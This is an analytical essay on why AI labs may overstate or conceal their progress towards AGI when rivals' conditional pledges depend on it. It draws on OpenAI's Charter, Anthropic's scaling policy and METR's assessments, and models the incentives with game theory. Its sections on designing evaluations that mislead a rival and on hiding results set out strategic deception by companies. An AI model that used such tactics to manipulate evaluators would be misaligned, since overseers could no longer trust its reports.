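# Incentives to overstate or conceal progress towards AGI when rivals' promises depend on it

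## Pledges that depend on how close a rival is to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are competing to build systems roughly that capable, and many of the people who run these companies think a hurried race could end in disaster. Some developers have therefore promised to stop, slow down or help a competitor depending on how far that competitor has got, and outsiders have urged them to promise more. These promises are conditional commitments, and the condition that brings one into force is its trigger.

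The standard example comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it pledged that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed this clause among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome, though Euronews (2026) reported that the company no longer promises to step aside.

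To apply the clause, someone has to judge the rival's values and caution, estimate its odds of success within two years, and compare its progress with OpenAI's, since the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do". OpenAI did not say who would decide this or by what test. Most of the relevant facts are private information, known only to the lab itself, such as results from unreleased models, plans for the next training run, and the share of its research that AI already does. Labs keep such facts out of public reports even when they give outside evaluators access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it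 could accelerate other developers.

A lab can exploit that gap by overstating its progress, so that others believe it is closer to AGI than it is, or by concealing its progress, so that they believe it is further away. Suppose a project's own staff put its chance of reaching AGI within two years at 30%. If its leaders persuade OpenAI that the figure is 60%, they lose a competitor and gain its help, while OpenAI gives up its own programme for a project that will probably miss the date. A project whose real odds are 60% might prefer OpenAI to believe 30%, if help would come with inspection or if the news would alarm a government. The pledge's wording also gives OpenAI a reason to overstate its own progress, because it can then argue that no rival has come close first and that the pledge does not apply.

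### Four kinds of pledge or threat

Stop-and-assist clauses are rare. Proposals to pause if rivals pause are more common because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab can risk slowing down alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge of this kind for employees to sign rather than companies. Once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed, each signatory would stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months. Anyone can count the signatures, but it is harder to tell whether a lab has slowed down, since staff who did not sign can carry on. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* instead takes effect when one developer discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so the other labs depend on that developer to test its model properly and report what it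 finds.

A third kind of pledge loosens a restraint when a rival makes progress. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI still uses this framework alongside its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. Because a release is public, this trigger is harder to fake than a forecast, but outsiders can still misjudge the safeguards behind the release.

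Anthropic has made a pledge that ends in a similar way. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A trailing rival could therefore end the delay early by overstating its progress, or prolong it by hiding its progress while it catches up. A second commitment in the appendix is closer to a mutual pause. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the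 information to determine whether a scenario applies.

Readers sometimes disagree about whether a pledge depends on rivals. Anthropic's earlier policy set a condition on its own models: "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that his writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read an unwritten exception for rivals into the promised delay.

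The fourth kind is a threat to obstruct whoever gets close to AGI, and it has been described mainly for states rather than companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state can expect sabotage of its AI project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", whether or not it does. The sabotage could be covert, a cyberattack or a physical strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A mistaken belief would then do far more harm. Companies can't launch missiles, but they have the same incentive to hide their progress, and their rivals can obstruct them in milder ways, such as lobbying for rules that bind the leader.

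The table shows what each arrangement rewards, based on the form of the pledges rather than on known cases of bluffing.

| Pledge or threat | Who gains by overstating | Who gains by concealing | What a false belief costs the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stop and assist the project that is ahead | A weaker project that wants help; the promising lab, if it wants to avoid stepping aside | A leader that wants neither a partner nor an inspection | The promising lab abandons its work for a weak project, or goes on racing a strong one |
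| (b) Pause if rivals pause | A lagging lab that hopes to frighten the leaders into a joint pause | A lab that keeps working during the pause | Honest labs lose ground to a cheat, or everyone stops over a false alarm |
| (c) Relax safeguards if a rival advances without them | A laggard that wants to end a leader's safety delay | An incautious lab that wants careful rivals to stay slow | Careful labs weaken their safeguards for nothing, or bear the cost of caution alone |
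| (d) Obstruct a rival that gets close | A weak project that wants concessions and will risk an attack | A strong project that wants to finish undisturbed | Rivals attack a harmless project, or leave a dangerous one alone |

If a pledge lets a lab loosen its own rules when a careless competitor is close to AGI, a lab that wants to loosen them has an incentive to exaggerate the competitor's progress.

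### One statement, several audiences

The table lists overstaters and concealers separately, though a single lab often has both motives. Investors and recruits want to hear that the lab is ahead, but regulators, rivals and foreign governments read the same announcement. It may lead a regulator to restrict the lab, a rival to drop a safety delay or a foreign government to consider sabotage.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 amid talk of a "generational leap" toward AGI. Around the same time, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public that autumn put it under conflicting pressures too. Its prospectus warned that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential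 risk, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing as playing the danger down. He thought Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

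The sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center had led a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories.

Sentences like these need not contradict one another, because a company can believe both that it's moving fast and that moving fast is dangerous. But mixed incentives make a lab's claims hard to correct for. If the lab only ever had reason to exaggerate its progress, a listener could discount its claims. When it also has reason to look slower, the listener knows that a claim may be skewed but not in which direction.

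### Bluffs and honest mistakes

A lab can leave others with a false belief about its progress by lying (saying what its leaders believe is untrue), by telling only selected truths, or by staying silent. It may also be sincerely wrong about its own progress, which is never a bluff. A lie about progress is always a bluff, but selective truth and silence are bluffs only when they are meant to mislead, since labs also keep secrets from thieves and competitors for ordinary reasons.

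A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's figures shows how hard it is to classify a real case. The dispute concerned a threshold in the company's safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, rather than AGI itself. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up of its research from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that a private version, which METR read, expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR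 agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

The public wording was selective. It would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from its threshold than the private report indicated, though nobody has shown that it was a lie, since 1.97 is less than 2. Whether it was a bluff depends on Anthropic's motive. The reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's assessment does not establish that motive, because keeping research secrets from other developers may slow a dangerous race but also protects a commercial lead.

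Honest error may explain part of what happened. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He also explains that a lab may notice an acceleration late because, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the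 models being tested is already over.

If a conditional pledge leads a lab to weaken its safeguards because a rival wrongly estimated its own progress towards AGI, the immediate effect is the same whether the rival lied or made a bad forecast. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because penalties may deter lying but do little to prevent honest misjudgments.

### Why a false claim about AGI is hard to prove

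Proving that a lab lied about whether it has AGI requires showing that its claim was false and that the lab knew it. Even showing that the claim was false is difficult. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might outperform people at tasks worth 60% of the wages paid for computer work, but only 35% of the wages paid for all work. One lab could then announce AGI by counting only computer work, while another denied it by counting all work, without either lying. They could also disagree about how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows.

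The Charter's suggested trigger adds a forecast to the definition. If a lab puts its odds of success at 60% and two years pass without AGI, the estimate may still have been honest. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts fail four times in ten, and nobody can repeat the two years to test the estimate.

More exact wording helps, but it still leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. One is a set of models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a combined gain of 9×, so two such years in one would bring about 81× (9 × 9). To judge whether progress has doubled, the company must compare its actual pace with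 the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, which nobody can observe. It must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". People had disagreed about whether the threshold is met when overall progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI tools. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it is not. On one reading of the older text, a lab could therefore have honestly reported in June that it had crossed the threshold and in July that it had not, with the same models and data.

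The second step, showing what the speaker knew, requires records from inside the lab. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that Anthropic's published risk reports still largely rely on self-reporting. The most useful records would be a company's internal forecasts, compared with what it told the public at the time. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts of how future models would perform.

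## When a lab's claim about its own progress can be believed

A rival that cannot see a lab's internal forecasts can still ask whether a lab in a weaker position would have made the same claim. Economists have studied versions of this question since the 1970s, mostly with examples from hiring, sales and the courts. Their models also apply to pledges about AGI, because there too one side knows a fact and the other has to make a decision that depends on it.

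Suppose a rival has promised to stop its own AGI work once it thinks a certain lab has at least a 0.5 probability of reaching AGI within two years. It currently puts that probability at 0.3. The lab is "close" if it will reach AGI in that time and "distant" if it won't. Either way, it gains 10 units of benefit if the rival stops. To make the incentives easier to follow, assume the lab knows whether it is close or distant, although no real lab knows this for certain.

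### Announcements that cost nothing

If the lab simply announces that it is close, the statement is cheap talk: it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. If the rival believed such statements, a distant lab would make them too, since it would also gain 10. The rival would therefore hear the same announcement from every lab. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

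P(close, given the announcement) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

The rival has learned nothing, so it carries on.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes the same problem with a job applicant, Sally, who wants a demanding, well-paid job whether or not she has the ability for it. Her employer therefore learns nothing when she says she is able. But if a less able Sally would be miserable in the job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. Similarly, a rival could believe a lab's claim to be close to AGI if the lab wanted the rival to stop only when the claim was true. A lab that was far from AGI and cared mainly about safety might want a rival it considered careful to continue, because stopping that rival would leave the field to less careful developers. But the rival usually can't observe the lab's motives any better than its progress.

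Denials are no more informative. If every lab wants to look distant, every lab will say that it is, and the rival's belief again doesn't change. The same is true if half of all labs want to look close, half want to look distant, and a lab's motive has nothing to do with its real progress. The rival can then infer from a statement what the lab wants people to think, but it still puts the probability at 0.3 after either a boast or a denial.

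If labs close to AGI mostly wanted to hide their progress and distant labs mostly wanted to impress, a rival could infer the opposite of what a lab claimed, but only until the labs noticed. Once rivals took boasting as a sign that a lab was far from AGI, a close lab would boast to appear far from it.

A lab's claim can carry some information if the lab wants to exaggerate only a little, perhaps because it wants a rival to scale back but doesn't want to alarm a government. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker in this position reports only a range in which the truth lies. To see why, suppose the lab's true probability of reaching AGI in two years is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The rival scales back its work in proportion to its estimate of that probability, and the lab wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high.

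The rival can't rely on an exact claim here. A lab at 0.4 would claim 0.5, the rival would learn to subtract 0.1, and the lab would then claim 0.6. But suppose the lab can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The rival takes the average of each range, so it believes 0.15 after the lower claim and 0.65 after the higher one. A lab at 0.2 would like the rival to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like the rival to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both averages, so it has no preference between the two claims. Every other lab prefers the true claim.

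If the lab wants to exaggerate by an amount b, the dividing point is ½ − 2b. It falls to zero when b reaches 0.25, and talk conveys nothing from then on. A vague statement may be the most that a lab with mixed motives can credibly make, so a rival shouldn't dismiss it merely for being vague. A promise to stop altogether leaves little room for this kind of partial honesty, though. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that talk is always uninformative if the speaker wants the listener to take the same action whatever the truth is.

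The argument so far assumes that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin themselves remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and laboratory experiments have tested by how much.

### Demonstrations that a distant lab could not afford

A lab can make its claim more credible by doing something that wouldn't be worth doing if the claim were false. This is called a costly signal, and the standard model of it, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about education. In the model's example, able workers produce 2 units of output and other workers produce 1, but an employer can't tell them apart. A given amount of education takes an able worker half as much effort as anyone else. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Able workers get the education because it raises their pay by 1 and takes effort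 equivalent to 0.75. The others don't, because for them the effort is equivalent to 1.5. The employer can now identify the able workers, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

A lab could do something similar by letting the rival choose a set of unsolved research problems and having its system solve them by a deadline. Suppose this costs a close lab 3, mainly in computing power and staff time. A distant lab could only fake the result by secretly hiring large teams of experts, at a cost of 14. The close lab gains 10 − 3 = 7 by giving the demonstration, while the distant lab would lose 4. Only a close lab gives it, so the rival's belief rises to 1 if it sees the demonstration and falls to 0 if it doesn't. This works whenever

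cost to a close lab < benefit of persuading the rival < cost to a distant lab.

A rival that pledges more has to ask for harder proof, because persuading it is worth more. If the rival promised to help as well as stop, persuading it might be worth 15, and a distant lab would then gain 1 by faking the demonstration. The rival could make faking unprofitable again by asking for a larger demonstration. If all costs rise in proportion to its size, a demonstration 1.2 times as large costs a close lab 3.6 and a distant lab 16.8, so the distant lab would lose by faking it.

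Spending is better evidence that a lab is close to AGI when the same action would cost a distant lab more. An enormous data centre costs a well-funded distant lab as much as a close one. Building it may show that investors are confident or that the lab's leaders sincerely expect to succeed, but leaders who are wrong would spend just as much. A demonstration of what a system can do now shows progress without relying on the leaders' expectations, though the rival still has to judge whether that ability means AGI within two years.

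Signals can also waste resources. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 separates the workers in Spence's example, and the higher ones only cost the able workers more. Spence also found that signalling can leave people worse off than if nobody signalled. The same could happen here if the rival initially believed there was a 0.6 probability that the lab was close. The rival would then stop without seeing any evidence, and both close and distant labs would get 10 without spending anything. Once the rival began to expect a demonstration, a close lab would have to spend 3 to get the same 10, and a distant lab would get nothing. The rival would be better off, because it would no longer stop for distant labs.

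A lab that wants to show it is far from AGI needs to do something that would hurt a lab close to AGI more. For example, it could agree not to start any large training run for two years. Suppose the lab would lose 3 units of value from this pause if it had no promising run planned, and 14 if it was on the verge of AGI. If it gains 10 by avoiding a hostile response from its rival, only a lab far from AGI will make the offer. If a lab close to AGI made the offer anyway and kept its word, the pause would still slow it down.

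Penalties can turn ordinary statements into costly signals. If a lab far from AGI expected to lose more than 10 for falsely claiming to be close, it would not make the claim, so the claim would be credible without a demonstration. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) proposed a related solution for goods whose quality is hard to describe, in which the seller offers a guarantee against an event that everyone can observe later, such as a car breaking down. A lab could likewise promise to pay its rival 14 if it had not built AGI within two years. The two companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as AGI, which is much harder than agreeing on whether a car has broken down.

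### Evidence that a lab can show or keep back

Some evidence is easy to check once a lab chooses to show it, such as an unreleased model that outsiders can run or dated records of research that the lab's systems completed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this kind of disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, with models of cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything.

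A lab with weak evidence may be unable to pass as average by keeping quiet. Grossman showed why, using the example of a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples afterwards, so the seller can't lie. If the seller says that a box holds "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

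The same reasoning applies to a lab with checkable evidence about its progress. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to support a probability of AGI within two years of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and the rival starts with the average, 0.3. Suppose also that the rival gives up more of its work as its estimate rises, so the lab benefits from any increase. If all labs stayed silent, the rival would assign each of them 0.3. Labs with evidence for 0.4 or 0.5 would therefore do better by showing it, and once they did, the rival would lower its estimate for the silent labs to 0.2.

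| Step in the reasoning | Labs that now reveal their evidence | Labs still silent | Rival's belief about a silent lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Economists call this process unravelling. The labs needn't go through these steps, since each can foresee the outcome. In the end only the weakest lab has no reason to speak, and its silence reveals that it is the weakest. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this result for a salesman who may report or conceal facts about his product. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

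If the rival's only decision is whether to stop at 0.5, as in the original pledge, the process can end early. The lab with evidence for 0.5 reveals it, and the rival stops. The other four gain nothing by revealing theirs, and the rival estimates their average at 0.25, so it is right to continue. The pledge therefore works even though most labs reveal nothing.

Milgrom acknowledged that his assumptions were strong, since the buyer must be able to check both the product information and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A lab that ran its model on 20 tests and could publish only three results would publish the best three. A sceptical rival should then assume that none of the other 17 results is better than the weakest of those three.

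Unravelling also breaks down if a lab might have no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has learned anything, so they can't tell an uninformed manager from one who is hiding bad news.

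Suppose that half of all labs have no checkable evidence, and that the rival's belief about those labs is still 0.3 on average. If labs with evidence for 0.1 or 0.2 hide it among them, the rival's belief about a silent lab is

(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.26.

The 0.5 is the share of labs without evidence, each 0.1 is the share with evidence at one of the two weak levels, and 0.7 is the total share that stays silent. Labs at both weak levels do better by staying silent, which gets them 0.26, than by revealing their evidence. A lab with evidence for 0.3 still prefers to reveal it, so the unravelling stops there.

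The problem is worse when labs close to AGI want to look distant. As before, there are two kinds of lab, close and distant, and a rival initially puts the probability that a lab is close at 0.3. The rival will take some unwelcome step, such as demanding an inspection, if that probability reaches 0.5. Distant labs that can prove they are distant will do so. The remaining share p of distant labs have no proof, so they stay silent, as do all close labs. The rival therefore puts the probability that a silent lab is close at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7p).

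If every distant lab had proof, p, the share without it, would be 0, and a rival could infer from a lab's silence that it was close. If half of them lack proof, the rival puts the probability that a silent lab is close at only 0.46 and does nothing. Close labs can hide whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. In practice p may be much higher, because a distant lab can hardly prove that it has no powerful system by showing a weak one. A lab that does have a powerful system can prove it by showing it, so unravelling protects better against overstating than against concealing.

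Revealing evidence can also harm a lab by giving away secrets. Smith describes models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. In the example with five levels of evidence, suppose this cost is equivalent to a drop of 0.12 in the rival's belief. The lab at 0.5 still reveals its evidence, since it gains 0.2 over the silent average of 0.3. That lowers the average for silent labs to 0.25, so the lab at 0.4 gains 0.15 by revealing its evidence too. The silent average then falls to 0.2. The lab at 0.3 would gain only 0.1, less than the cost, so it stays silent along with the two below it. If the cost were above 0.2, no lab would reveal its evidence.

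Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that disclosing results in full can hurt a lab. Rivals can't tell whether a redaction hides strong results or weak ones, since either may reveal useful secrets.

Whether openness helps or hurts a lab depends on how its competitors respond. Smith distinguishes good news that leads competitors to cut back from good news that encourages them. Proof that one lab is ahead might persuade a rival to stop, but it might also show the rival that a research method is worth copying. Smith also summarises a model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party more likely to do something that harms the company, so the company may reveal only moderately good results. A lab that wanted to please investors without provoking a government would have a similar reason to show some of its progress and hide the most impressive part.

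### When the lab designs its own test

A lab can also influence its rival by choosing what evidence is produced. For example, it could design the evaluation that will decide whether the pledge takes effect. Even if the lab commits to that design and reports the result honestly, and the rival knows all this, the lab may still be able to manipulate the rival.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed otherwise with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, chooses the investigation but must report everything it finds. The AGI pledge has the same numbers, with the lab as prosecutor and the rival as judge.

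The lab first makes sure that it will always pass its test if it is close. It then makes the test as easy as it can for a distant lab without destroying the rival's confidence in a pass. If a distant lab passes with probability q, the rival's belief after a pass is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). This stays at 0.5 or above as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the best choice for the lab is q = 3/7. The lab then passes with probability

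0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

The rival stops 60% of the time, although it knows there is only a 30% chance that the lab is close. Half of those stops are mistakes. The rival would stop 30% of the time with a perfect test, and never without a test.

After a pass, the rival is right to believe that the lab is close with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule requires the rival's possible beliefs after the test to average out to its starting belief, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The lab designed the test so that a fail lowers the belief to 0, which does the lab no extra harm, and a pass raises it just far enough.

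The rival also gains nothing from the test, even if it is run honestly and its results are reported correctly. The rival decides correctly if it stops when the lab is close or carries on when the lab is distant. Without a test, it always carries on and is right 70% of the time. With the lab's test, it correctly stops about 30% of the time and correctly carries on about 40% of the time, so it is still right about 70% of the time.

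If the rival's starting belief is below its threshold, the highest probability of a pass is the starting belief divided by the threshold. This suggests that the rival can defend itself by raising the threshold. If it starts at 0.3 and stops only when its belief reaches 0.8, the lab can pass with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The probability of a false pass falls from 0.3 to 0.075, and a close lab still passes every time. The lab has to make its test much stricter, so that a distant lab passes only about 11% of the time.

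If the threshold is high, the rival may go on racing even when the lab is close and has passed an honestly designed test, because such a test can still be imperfect. For example, if a close lab passes 90% of the time and a distant lab 20% of the time, a pass raises the rival's belief that the lab is close from 0.3 to about 0.66. That is enough for a threshold of 0.5 but not for one of 0.8.

Designing the test also helps a lab conceal progress. Suppose a rival puts the probability that the lab is close to AGI at 0.7, and will take a step the lab doesn't want if that probability is 0.5 or higher. Without new evidence, the rival will act. The lab designs a test that always clears a distant lab and clears a close one slightly less than 3/7 of the time. A cleared lab is close with probability just under 0.5, so the rival doesn't act. The other result proves that the lab is close. Since 0.7 × 4/7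 = 0.4, the test cuts the probability that the rival acts from 1 to about 0.4. If the lab really is close, the test reveals this about 57% of the time, whereas a perfect test always would.

A lab could build such a test by setting tasks that even a very capable system sometimes fails, or by making little effort to get its model's best performance. If the rival acted only when its belief reached 0.8, the lab wouldn't need a test, because a starting belief of 0.7 would already be too low. The table gives the probability that the pledge or threat takes effect in each case.

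| Starting belief and threshold | What the lab wants | No test | Perfect test | Test the lab prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, threshold 0.5 | The rival to stop | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, threshold 0.8 | The rival to stop | 0 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 0.7, threshold 0.5 | No response | 1 | 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| 0.7, threshold 0.8 | No response | 0 | 0.7 | 0, by avoiding any test |

A rival can't guard against both overstatement and concealment by moving one threshold. Raising it makes overstating harder but leaves more labs that are close to AGI undisturbed, and lowering it does the reverse.

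### If the lab can choose again

These results rest mainly on the assumption that the lab commits to the test in advance and reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this is a reasonable approximation in some settings. Medical researchers, for example, must register a clinical trial's design before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. The assumption can be weakened slightly to let the lab withhold a result, as long as the rival knows which test the lab ran and can verify anything it reports, because the rival will then treat silence as a fail.

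Without such a commitment, the test soon loses its value. If a distant lab can try three times and report only a pass, its chance of passing at least once rises from 3/7 to 1 − (4/7)³, or about 81%. After a reported pass, a rival that knew about the extra attempts would put the probability that the lab was close at 0.35 and would carry on. If the rival didn't know about them, it would stop 87% of the time instead of 60%.

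*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the speaker can sometimes dictate the official report. Under the pledge, a lab that could secretly dictate a pass 20% of the time would have to design a stricter test to make up for it. The genuine test could let a lab far from AGI pass at most 2/7 of the time, and the rival would still stop with a total probability of 0.6. But if the lab could dictate the result more than 3/7 of the time, no test would work, because even with a perfect one, too many passes would be fake for the rival to believe any of them. A lab that wants to persuade others therefore has some incentive to give up control over its evaluators.

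The basic model also assumes that the lab knows no more than the rival does when it designs the test. This fits a company that adopts an evaluation policy years before it knows how its research will turn out, but fits poorly if the lab already knows that it is close to AGI. Such a lab could choose a test that no distant lab would pass, so a sceptical rival might take an easier test as a sign that the lab is far from AGI. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a speaker can never gain more in other communication games than it does in theirs, so the probability of 0.6 is best read as an upper limit for a rival that reasons correctly. A rival that accepted every pass without considering how easy the test was could do much worse.

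The lab must also know the rival's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's. If the lab designs its test for a rival whose belief is 0.3 but the rival's belief is actually 0.2, a pass raises it only to about 0.37, which isn't enough to persuade the rival to stop. To be safe, the lab could design the test for a belief of 0.2, so that a lab far from AGI passes 25% of the time instead of 43%. If the rival's belief turns out to be 0.3, and that figure is accurate, the rival will stop with probability 0.475, and the share of mistaken stops will fall from a half to about 37%. A rival can therefore get a more informative test by not revealing its estimate.

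## Models of technology races in which progress is hidden

A real competitor has more options than the rival in the previous examples, which had only one decision to make, such as whether to stop. If it hears that another lab is close to AGI, it can bring forward its next training run, cut short its safety tests or ask a government to step in, and the government may be able to sabotage the other lab's project. Whether a lab benefits from overstating or concealing its progress depends on which response it expects.

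Economists and political scientists have modelled all of these responses. The players in their models are usually firms or states racing for a powerful technology. Few of the models include a promise like OpenAI's, and in some, players cannot lie. Where a model lacks a feature that matters for AGI pledges, a short extension below shows what adding it would do. These extensions are inferences from the models, not results from the original papers.

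### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

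The teams' choices depend on what they know. The table gives their safety levels, which cannot exceed 1, in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to a race between two teams.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Risk of disaster if e = 1, μ = 2 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) | 0 | 50% |
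| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leader, where Δ is its lead | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case when enmity between teams is strong, but it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is weaker and capabilities are low.

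In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs that now measure how much their own systems speed up research have moved towards the case in which each team knows only its own capability. They can still choose whether to let rivals see those measurements.

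Teams in this model cannot lie, but an example shows how a trailing team could gain by understating its capability. Suppose e = 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and the leader believes whatever the other team tells it. If the trailing team is honest, the leader sees a lead of 0.3, sets its safety at 0.3 and scores 1.2. The trailing team could match that score only by taking no precautions. If it instead claims a capability of 0.7, the leader sees a lead of 0.8, raises its safety to 0.8 and scores only 0.7. The trailing team can then win with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it almost an even chance of a working AI.

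Overstating its capability does not help the trailing team. If its capability were really 0.7 and it claimed 1.2, the leader would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.3 and still win, and the risk of disaster would rise from 20% to 70%. In this extension, the leader can respond to a strong rival only by going faster, so no team has a reason to look stronger than it is. A stop-and-assist clause would give the leader another response and so create a reason to exaggerate.

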